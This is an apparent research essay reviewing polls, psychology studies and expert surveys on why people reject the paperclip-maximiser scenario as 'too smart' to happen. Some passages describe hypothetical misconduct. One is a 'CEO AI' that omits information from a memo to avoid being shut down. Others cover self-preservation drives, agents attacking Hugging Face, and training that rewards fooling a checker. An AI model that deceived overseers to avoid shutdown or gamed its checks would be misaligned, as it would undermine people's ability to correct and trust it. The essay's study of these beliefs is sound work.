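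None of these groups is made up of people who skilfully carry out a terrible plan. The video game player comes closest, because he puts a trivial thing ahead of an important one, and the students attribute cases like his to obsession, compulsion or addiction. A machine that turns everything into paperclips looks a lot like an addict, which may be part of why people call it stupid, although an addict, unlike the machine, often wishes he could stop.

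Aczel and colleagues also rewrote six stories so that the same action had either serious or negligible consequences. Serious consequences roughly tripled the odds that a student would call the action stupid, raising the share of such answers from 56% to about 80%. The paperclip machine may therefore seem stupid partly because its story ends with the destruction of the world, but this is a guess based on six stories about everyday mishaps.

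### Does wickedness look like incompetence?

People might also reason backwards from what the machine does. It kills everyone, so it can't be all that bright.

There is good evidence that people judge one another this way, even though they deny it. Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, first asked 98 people whether knowing about a man's shoplifting, neglect of an elderly parent or infidelity would tell them anything about his competence as a waiter, engineer or doctor. For all three jobs, 82% said it wouldn't. But in six further studies with 1,567 participants, people rated wrongdoers, including those who had cheated on laboratory tasks or played selfishly in economic games, as less competent.

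Stellar and Willer found that participants judged wrongdoers less able, apparently because bad behaviour looks like a failure to understand other people. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the wrongdoer was highly socially intelligent. These results went against what Stellar and Willer call the "evil genius" hypothesis, that people would credit the ruthless with extra ability because nothing holds them back.

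If people judge machines in the same way, they will see the paperclip maximiser's disregard for everyone as a failure to understand people, which leads to the comprehension version of the objection. The story should then sound less contradictory when the storyteller makes clear how well the machine understands people. Both ideas are plausible, but Stellar and Willer studied only human wrongdoers.

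There is also some evidence that people infer character from ability. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, participants rated experts who had made a mistake as less moral than experts who hadn't, even though they had read that every expert examined the problem carefully. But people don't always expect someone more able to be gentler. In a small experiment in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, participants thought a competent person was more likely than a warm one to favour judging moral choices by their results.

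### Do people expect a smarter AI to be kinder?

*Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) is the research closest to the objection. It reports nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British. In several of them, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In both versions, a scientific breakthrough raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants rated OmegaAI as more moral after the breakthrough, although they had read nothing about its values changing.

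Participants might have meant only that the AI would understand morality better, which Bostrom could accept. So in later studies, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the AI had. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing our moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. In one study, the breakthrough raised participants' ratings of OmegaAI's moral competence by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale and of its moral motivation by about 1.75. Their ratings of Tom's moral motivation rose by only about 0.84.

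This is direct evidence that people make the inference behind the worth version of the objection, even after hearing a definition of intelligence very like Bostrom's. In the final study, 365 participants rated how much the breakthrough itself would change the AI or the man, and they still expected moral motivation to increase.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. OmegaAI started with very low intelligence, and people may doubt that such a feeble machine could be motivated by anything, so part of the increase may come from crediting it with a mind at all. One of the three questions about motivation also asked whether the AI would be unbiased and impartial, which people might expect of a machine without thinking it kind. More importantly, participants were never told that OmegaAI had a harmful or worthless goal, so the studies didn't test whether people would expect it to abandon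 one.

Participants also didn't always find a more intelligent AI reassuring. In the final study, they expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In other studies, the perceived danger fell slightly or didn't change. Myers and Everett suggest two opposing effects: a more capable machine could do more harm, but people also expect it to have better intentions. Someone can therefore think that intelligence makes machines kinder and still worry about AI.

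People also seem to picture a bad machine differently from a bad person. Participants trusted an immoral Tom even less than an immoral OmegaAI. Myers and Everett think this may be because people find it less natural to imagine an AI being deliberately cruel, and so put its bad behaviour down to a failure to understand right and wrong, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, it would help explain why the scenario sounds like a contradiction, because someone who can't imagine a malicious machine will conclude that one that killed everybody was confused. The paperclip maximiser is neither malicious nor confused, and people have little experience of anything like that.

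The source of the inference is unclear. People may be applying their beliefs about humans to machines, but that doesn't easily explain why the effect was often stronger for the AI. They may also assume that an AI's developers will look after its ethics, which would make this a form of the competent-designer version. Myers and Everett doubt this second explanation, because participants made the same inference about Tom and because the breakthrough concerned only intelligence. They also mention a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality, so people don't assume that every route to greater intelligence makes someone morally better.

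### Are cleverer people better behaved?

Experience may play a part too. If more intelligent people tend to commit fewer crimes, someone might extend the pattern to machines.

Offenders do tend to have lower IQs, but the link is modest. *Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, puts their average IQ 8 to 10 points below other people's and the correlation between IQ and crime at about −0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

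Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, examined the records of 700,514 Swedish men who took an intelligence test when called up for military service at about 18. On a nine-point scale, men with a violent conviction averaged about 3.8 and other men 5.2. The link between score and conviction had a strength of −0.19 in their statistical model, and barely changed when they adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town.

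They then compared full brothers, who share parents, a home and many of their genes, and the link weakened to −0.10. If one man has a 6.6% chance of a violent conviction, the average for the full brothers in the study, a man who scored two points higher would have a chance of roughly 3% in the general comparison and roughly 4.4% in the comparison between brothers. Errors in the test explain some of the difference, but Frisell and colleagues calculate that they are unlikely to explain all of it. So something that brothers share, in their upbringing or their genes, accounts for part of the link. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* reports that, also in Sweden, sons of men with criminal records tend to score lower on such tests, which the researchers attribute to genes that father and son share rather than to the father's behaviour.

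The rest of the link may have little to do with values. Conviction records include only people who got caught, and a man with good career prospects has more to lose by hitting someone. Studies that ask people about their values have produced conflicting results. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a study of more than 15,000 Australians in which more intelligent people were more likely to endorse benevolence. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people with higher cognitive ability endorsed moral values less strongly across the board.

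Even if intelligence and good behaviour are strongly linked in humans, the link might not hold for machines. Taller schoolchildren read better than shorter ones, mostly because they are older, so the link between height and reading doesn't extend to other tall animals. Intelligence may go with good behaviour in humans because of how families, schools and courts work, or because of how human brains develop, and a machine could become highly intelligent without any of these. Of the explanations for the objection, the one based on this human link has the weakest support, because none of these studies tested whether people base their expectations of AI on what they know about crime.

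### Could the intuition be right?

Expecting the next intelligent agent to be broadly like earlier ones is ordinary inductive reasoning and a sensible place to start, and explaining why people expect this doesn't show that they are wrong. Until recently, every highly intelligent agent that anyone had dealt with was human, and nearly all humans dislike pain, care about at least a few other people and want a life that we can recognise as a good one. Nobody has met a genius who would give up everything else in the world for paperclips, and even the worst people in history mostly wanted familiar things, such as power, revenge or glory.

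The strength of this reasoning depends on whether the next agent resembles the people we have met in the ways that matter. All of them had human brains and human childhoods, so even billions of them tell us little about a mind that had neither. This is a serious weakness if the machine is like Bostrom's sand-counter, built from scratch around a single goal, but less serious for language models, because they learn from so much human writing.

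People's experience with chatbots may strengthen the intuition. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments. But they attribute this mostly to the safety training that companies add, and note that capable models without it don't show the same agreement. So someone who expects a smarter chatbot to behave better may be right for now, but would be wrong about an equally smart one whose developer had skipped the safety training.

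## How common is the objection among the public?

In polls, most people don't dismiss the idea of AI destroying humanity, even though Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent AI to have better motives. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo on how likely they thought various predictions about AI were. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control.

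Polls from September 2026 found at least as much concern. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 63% called the risk moderate (26%), significant (20%) or almost certain (17%). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely.

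The timing probably matters too, because the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for slower development. But the concern hadn't passed by 8 October, when *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

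*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes an earlier survey of 3,008 registered voters, which the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, about half the Yahoo figure. The two polls surveyed different populations, and some people might take "destroy humanity" to mean something short of extinction. Only 6% of the voters put AI among their two most important issues, and nearly everyone who thought extinction likely left it off. Perhaps they think politicians can't do anything about it, or many people who tick "likely" may not hold the belief very firmly.

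Concern has also grown unevenly. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If concern had grown because people stopped believing that a superintelligence would be too smart to do something so stupid, it's hard to see why only liberals would have changed their minds. Politics seems a more likely explanation, especially as President Trump has dismissed the warnings, though that is a guess.

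### What do worried people have in mind?

A person can expect AI to destroy humanity and still think the paperclip story is nonsense, because they may fear what terrorists or governments would do with powerful AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. The 73% may therefore include people who fully accept the "too smart" objection.

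For example, Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, says he would have answered mostly as the majority did, but he also says that "machinery is not intelligent" and doesn't expect killer robots. He worries that scammers, thieves and people with an agenda can use AI to deceive others until society breaks down. The Yahoo poll would probably have counted him as someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, even though his reasons have nothing to do with the argument about superintelligence.

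Others share his view. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the sample must have called both predictions likely. Taken at their word, these people expect AI to destroy humanity without ever becoming smarter than us, though some may have answered carelessly or used "somewhat likely" to mean that they didn't know.

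Respondents to the Quinnipiac question had to choose between misuse and autonomous machines, so their answers don't show that they are relaxed about autonomous machines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Someone can have that worry and be even more worried about misuse.

Quinnipiac also asked about trust, which bears on the competent-designer version of the objection. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. These answers suggest that much of the public doesn't expect developers to take care of everything.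 Still, people may distrust the leaders' motives while thinking their engineers are excellent.

### What do people who disagree say?

The best evidence about people's reasons comes from a study of the CAIS statement, a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the research organization Rethink Priorities first surveyed Americans about it, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers briefly.

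Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 people in this second group who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments into themes, and another reviewed the results and coded them again. A comment could count towards more than one theme, but only if its writer had stated each one outright. For example, a comment that AI was nothing to worry about didn't count as denying that AI would cause extinction.

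| Theme | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

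The most common complaint is about how AI ranks against other threats. Many people objected to putting AI next to nuclear war or thought climate change more urgent, though some of them may well think AI is dangerous. This complaint is common partly because people were responding to a statement that compares AI with other threats and doesn't mention how a superintelligence would behave.

Rethink Priorities quotes several dozen of the comments. None of them contains the comprehension, worth or self-correction version of the objection. A few come near the competent-designer version. One person thought AI should be "easy to program to act in responsible ways", and another thought companies could clearly control exactly what their AI does, because most had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. A third wrote, "AI will always rely on humans." This is the premise of Samuel Butler's 1863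 argument, but the commenter doesn't say that a clever machine would spare us for that reason, and may only have meant that people will stay in charge.

Other comments are about motive. One person thought AI was unlikely to have "a reason to take over", since it has no emotions, and another couldn't see why AI would want us extinct. The paperclip story, in which the machine is simply indifferent to people, is meant to answer this question, but neither writer says that intelligence would restrain the machine. They sound more like the podcast guests who argued that AI lacks the drives that humans evolved.

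Many commenters found AI's stupidity reassuring. One said it was only "taking information and rewriting it", and another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down a text message reliably. Someone else felt safe because they were confident that AI would do only what its programmers had told it to do. That is almost the reverse of the comprehension version of the objection, in which people feel safe because they think a superintelligence wouldn't follow its instructions to the letter.

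All of this evidence dates from 2023, when it was much easier to think of AI as stupid. People who felt safe for that reason have since had to find another one or start worrying, and "it would be too smart for that" is an obvious candidate, so the objection may be more common now than these comments suggest. But people can also dismiss warnings about AI without having any view about superintelligence. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are really marketing their products.

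### How much do the answers depend on the question?

The format of a question about extinction can change the result several-fold. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely AI was to end humanity, without giving a time frame. That same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about the next 10 years and the next 50, and also had them choose the most likely cause of extinction from a short list.

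| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI end humanity, at any time? (YouGov) | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| Will AI cause extinction within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| Will AI cause extinction within 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Which cause of extinction is the likeliest? (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |

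All four figures can be right without anyone being confused. A person might think that AI could well cause human extinction within a few centuries, that it probably won't within 50 years, and that nuclear war is more likely to. But a journalist could use the first row to write that Americans are terrified of AI, or the last to write that they are indifferent.

The order of the questions in the YouGov poll mattered less than critics had expected. In its first survey that month, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Critics thought this might have primed people to worry. For the second survey, YouGov moved the question about the letter later, dropped the one about intelligence, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction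 and let people say that it was impossible. In both surveys, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

Naming a cause did affect people's answers. Before the second survey mentioned any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 66% were then at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone worried about that should also be worried about the human race ending. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending it. Some of the 46% who were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race may therefore just be reacting to a vivid possibility the pollster raised.

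One way to avoid this is to let people name the threats themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% would name AI. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI or robots.

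The true gap may be wider. Nearly everyone in the British survey filled in all three spaces, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two causes on average, which should have lowered the YouGov figure. The gap was reversed for climate change, with 58% writing it in and 38% choosing it from the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible once someone mentions it but rarely think of it themselves, or that they do think of it but fear looking silly. Either way, most Britons in 2024 had no objection to the paperclip story ready, because they weren't thinking about it.

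### Why is there no figure for the objection itself?

A poll that asks whether AI is likely to destroy humanity doesn't measure how many people hold the objection. Suppose Anna thinks a superintelligence would be far too wise to hurt us, but she expects terrorists to wipe us out with a virus that a lesser AI helped them design. Ben thinks a superintelligence would turn us all into paperclips, but he is sure that nobody will ever build one. Anna would answer yes even though she holds the objection, and Ben would answer no even though he doesn't.

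The extreme survey answers don't show how common the objection is either. In YouGov's second survey of 2023, 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Some of them may agree with Pinker, who calls the misaligned-AI scenarios self-refuting, but others may simply think that computers are too feeble.

Rethink Priorities' American survey gives a rough idea of how many people might have some use for the objection. An estimated 67% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to eventually become more intelligent than people, and 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. So at least 45% thought the first was at least moderately likely but not the second. Some of them may believe that a more intelligent AI would know better, but others may think that we would switch it off or that extinction won't happen for a century, or may never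 have considered the two questions together.

The coded comments don't help estimate how common the objection is. The researchers had no category for it and counted only what people stated outright, so some of the 80 who said AI wouldn't cause extinction may hold the objection without having stated it. Many of them gave no reason. The researchers also didn't code comments from people who agreed with the statement, a group that would include Anna. And the 342 were not a representative sample of Americans who disagree.

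Rethink Priorities raises the more basic doubt that people may not know why they believe what they do. Someone who finds the subject far-fetched may write down the first respectable reason that comes to mind, such as climate change. They might also have several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so answering the one they wrote down wouldn't change their opinion. This applies to the "too smart" objection too. Someone who raises it in conversation may have felt that the story was silly first and looked for a reason afterwards.

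Rethink Priorities recommends larger, representative surveys that measure how many people endorse each objection, but no pollster seems to have done this for the "too smart" one. A pollster could easily describe a superintelligence with a worthless goal, then ask respondents whether it would keep pursuing that goal and why. The difference between 9% and 17% in Britain suggests that offering a list of reasons instead would inflate the count. "It would be too intelligent to do something so stupid" sounds sensible, and plenty of people who had never thought of it would probably choose it. An open question would miss people who believe something of the kind but have never put it into words.

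## Why do AI researchers who reject the scenario reject it?

AI researchers who reject the paperclip scenario don't usually seem to think it contradicts itself. LeCun and Brooks have publicly said it does. But in the surveys and interviews that come closest to asking for reasons, researchers more often say that AI will have no goals of its own, that people will be able to control it, or that such capable machines are too far off to worry about. No survey seems to have asked researchers directly about the "too smart" objection, so this conclusion rests partly on how rarely they raised it when they had the chance.

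### Is AI a tool or an agent?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives the most detail about researchers' reasons. Severin Field ran its survey during a research fellowship in Cambridge, and the fellowship also funded the study. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some AI safety researchers from the same fellowship.

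Field drew the questions from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. Anthropic's language model Claude extracted the main objections and counterarguments, and Field turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

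| Statement, slightly shortened | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
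| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The "too smart" objection isn't among the top nine, which is some evidence that Gates's interviewees didn't raise it often. But Claude could have missed it or grouped it under a broader objection, such as the claim that the risks are overstated.

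The 37% who expect AI to be a tool don't need the "too smart" objection, because a machine without goals has no foolish goal to give up. The 35% who think people could switch the AI off don't need the objection either.

One respondent even used Bostrom's term, "orthogonal," to explain why people shouldn't worry. This person wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Pinker uses Hume in much the same way. The respondent's description was fair for a chatbot that waits for a question, but it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 much less well.

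Field concludes that experts hold one of two world views, seeing AI as either a "controllable tool" or an "uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected AIs to lack goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn the machines off. Those who expected self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned. Ratings of the statement about turning the machines off differed sharply, averaging 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it.

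These are patterns in the answers, though, and many respondents may not belong to either camp. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is a low threshold. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must have thought both, which is sensible because a danger can be real and still be exaggerated.

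### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature" than from disagreement with it. Many respondents certainly didn't know the vocabulary. One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to want the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match these results.)

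Many people who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" must still have accepted something like the idea, because half the sample agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation.

The link between familiarity and concern is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29% thought that AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. The first group was so small that this gap would disappear if two or three of its members changed their answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with that term, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41%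 of the rest.

Field's safety researchers probably account for a good part of these differences. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. Seven people who know the literature and are very worried can produce much of a weak correlation by themselves. Field had recruited most of them through a fellowship for people who work on AI safety.

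Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that reading about the arguments makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing enough engineering. Nine out of ten people didn't reply, so those who did may have had unusually strong views in either direction, as Field acknowledges.

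Field included a small experiment, which can get around the problem that people choose what they read. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read a short passage assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were about technological risk. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* explains the worry about misaligned AI, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is mainly about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or human extinction.

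Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four passages had similar effects, though respondents found Russell's the most convincing. The small change is weaker evidence than Field suggests for the idea that experts have robust world views and may be defensive about them. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to expect a change in professional opinions formed over years.

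The experiment couldn't show whether anyone gave up the "too smart" objection, because none of the nine statements measured it. But respondents also wrote what they found implausible, and the published examples are mostly complaints about evidence. One person saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from trends, and one of them said that if trends could predict the future, the stock market would have made them very rich.

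### What did researchers say in 2022?

The interviews that Field drew on are a better place to look for the objection, because researchers could answer in their own words. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major conferences in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations.

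Gates asked the researchers to imagine a "CEO AI" whose owner tells it to maximize profits while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates explained that it might be hard to get such a machine to do what people intended instead of what they had explicitly told it to do, then asked whether highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this is dangerous. The question gives anyone who holds the comprehension version of the objection an obvious opportunity to reply that a machine able to run a company would know what its owner meant.

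*Interviews* lists common reasons researchers gave for disagreeing, and neither that reply nor the worth version is among them. Some researchers expected the problem to be solved in the normal course of AI development. Others said that developers would test their systems and add safeguards before releasing them, or wouldn't give a machine an objective that caused such trouble. The remaining reasons were that humans have alignment problems too, and that alignment needn't be perfect.

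Gates then described the CEO AI leaving information out of a memo so that people wouldn't shut it down, and asked whether intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The two most common reasons for rejecting this argument were that nobody would design the machine's objective that way and that people or other AIs would be watching it. So when these researchers came close to the "too smart" objection, they usually gave the competent-designer version, trusting their own profession to be sensible and saying much less about whether the machine would be.

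The count is rough. One person assigned most of the labels to the transcripts, and nobody checked all of them. The label for problems that normal development would solve covered a wide mix of answers, possibly including a few from people who expected machines to understand us better.

In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the published transcripts, a computational neuroscientist raised the competent-designer version of the objection and then abandoned it. The neuroscientist completely agreed with the first argument, saying that people could never settle on a clear objective for such a machine. In response to the second, they said it seemed "pretty ridiculous" that a robot CEO's objective would be to maximize profit. They thought it should maximize happiness instead, either within the company or in the whole population.

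But happiness is the goal that goes wrong in the dopamine drip stories, and the neuroscientist immediately saw the problem. Even with that goal, they said, you could imagine many "pathological circumstances", because simple objectives have bad consequences in large, complex systems. They compared this to how a tiny change to a picture can make an image recognition program give a completely different answer.

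The neuroscientist accepted most of the argument but wasn't very worried. They thought general AI was more than 50 years away and didn't think their own research was contributing to the danger. They would start working on the problem only if they were convinced that the field was heading towards an existential risk in the next few years. Explaining goal independence to them would have made no difference, because they already thought the scenario was reasonable, just not urgent.

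The interviews also offer mixed evidence for Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity. Of the 55 researchers who said at some point that the first argument was valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Field would expect newcomers like these to find the argument convincing once someone explained it. But another 40 researchers heard the same explanation and never called the argument valid, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason researchers reject it.

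When Gates contacted the interviewees five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. These results are more encouraging than Field's, perhaps because the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and people could raise their own doubts. But Gates had no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" doesn't necessarily mean that someone became more worried.

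### Which explanations did they like?

In a later pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on AIs that seek power came last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and more material from people who work on AI.

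Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, so this is limited evidence that a thought experiment like the paperclip maximiser is a poor way to introduce the subject to researchers. As a commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out, the part of Steinhardt's series in the study barely mentions alignment and never explicitly claims that AI could threaten our existence. Researchers may have liked it because it contained little they disagreed with.

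The runner-up, a talk by Gates (2022), is harder to explain that way. Gates spends the first 23 minutes on the case for existential risk, including the claim that an AI might harm us out of indifference, as people step on ants without hating them. The participants probably knew that Gates was running the study and could have been polite, although Gates says they seemed quite happy to criticize. The talk also reported what other AI researchers thought, which may have appealed to an audience that wanted to hear from its own field.

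### What worries them instead?

In a much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently written papers on AI or related subjects. The responses came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the responses in June and July 2024, so the survey can't show what researchers think now.

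Only 3.4% of the researchers who answered named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

The 3.4% excludes some closely related worries. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% named superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% had unspecified fears about safety, and 1% feared that humans would lose their power to act. Including these brings the total to as much as 12%, though some answers may be counted twice.

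Researchers can also consider an outcome possible without it being their greatest worry. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike that survey, partly because researchers may have no special ability to forecast what it asks about, but its result is compatible with theirs.

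Doubts about AGI can explain only part of the researchers' lack of worry about extinction. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% vs. 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). But the great majority of them still named something else, so they must have had other reasons.

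A few of the answers hint at the researchers' reasons. One researcher worried about people using "way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit" rather than about a superintelligence going rogue, and many members of the public share that fear of misuse. Another, who had no worries, wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software," which matches the view of AI as a controllable tool that Field describes. Neither researcher says that the paperclip story contradicts itself, but O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask about that.

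### How have the reasons changed?

Recent progress has probably weakened the argument that human-level AI is far off more than any other. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, has publicly given two reasons for not being alarmed. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017) reports that he expected machines as smart as humans eventually, but thought they were very far off. *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), which introduces a podcast from the Canadian research institute Amii, quotes him on control: "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." He may have believed both all along, but only the second still applies if such machines arrive soon.

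Some people who work on AI safety have also become less worried, more because they think AI can be controlled than because they think the danger is far off. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in the field because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

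Dalrymple is the closest of these researchers to the worth version of the objection. The Cognitive Revolution episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) links his lower estimate to moral realism and the wisdom of AI systems. He argues that it is crucial whether aligned AIs can recognize shared notions of good and band together to defend them. But he doesn't assume that a machine will be good just because it is clever. He is talking about AIs that developers have already aligned, and he worries that training that rewards them for fooling a checker could corrupt them.

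## What happened when arguments for AI risk were tested on people?

Severin Field's attempt to change AI experts' minds with a short reading passage was too small to show a clear effect. In most similar experiments on the public, participants became slightly more worried about AI. But nobody measured the "too smart" objection. Researchers asked how concerned people were, or how likely they thought AI was to wipe us out, and as with the polls, the answers don't show what people expect of a superintelligence.

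### Can an essay change people's minds?

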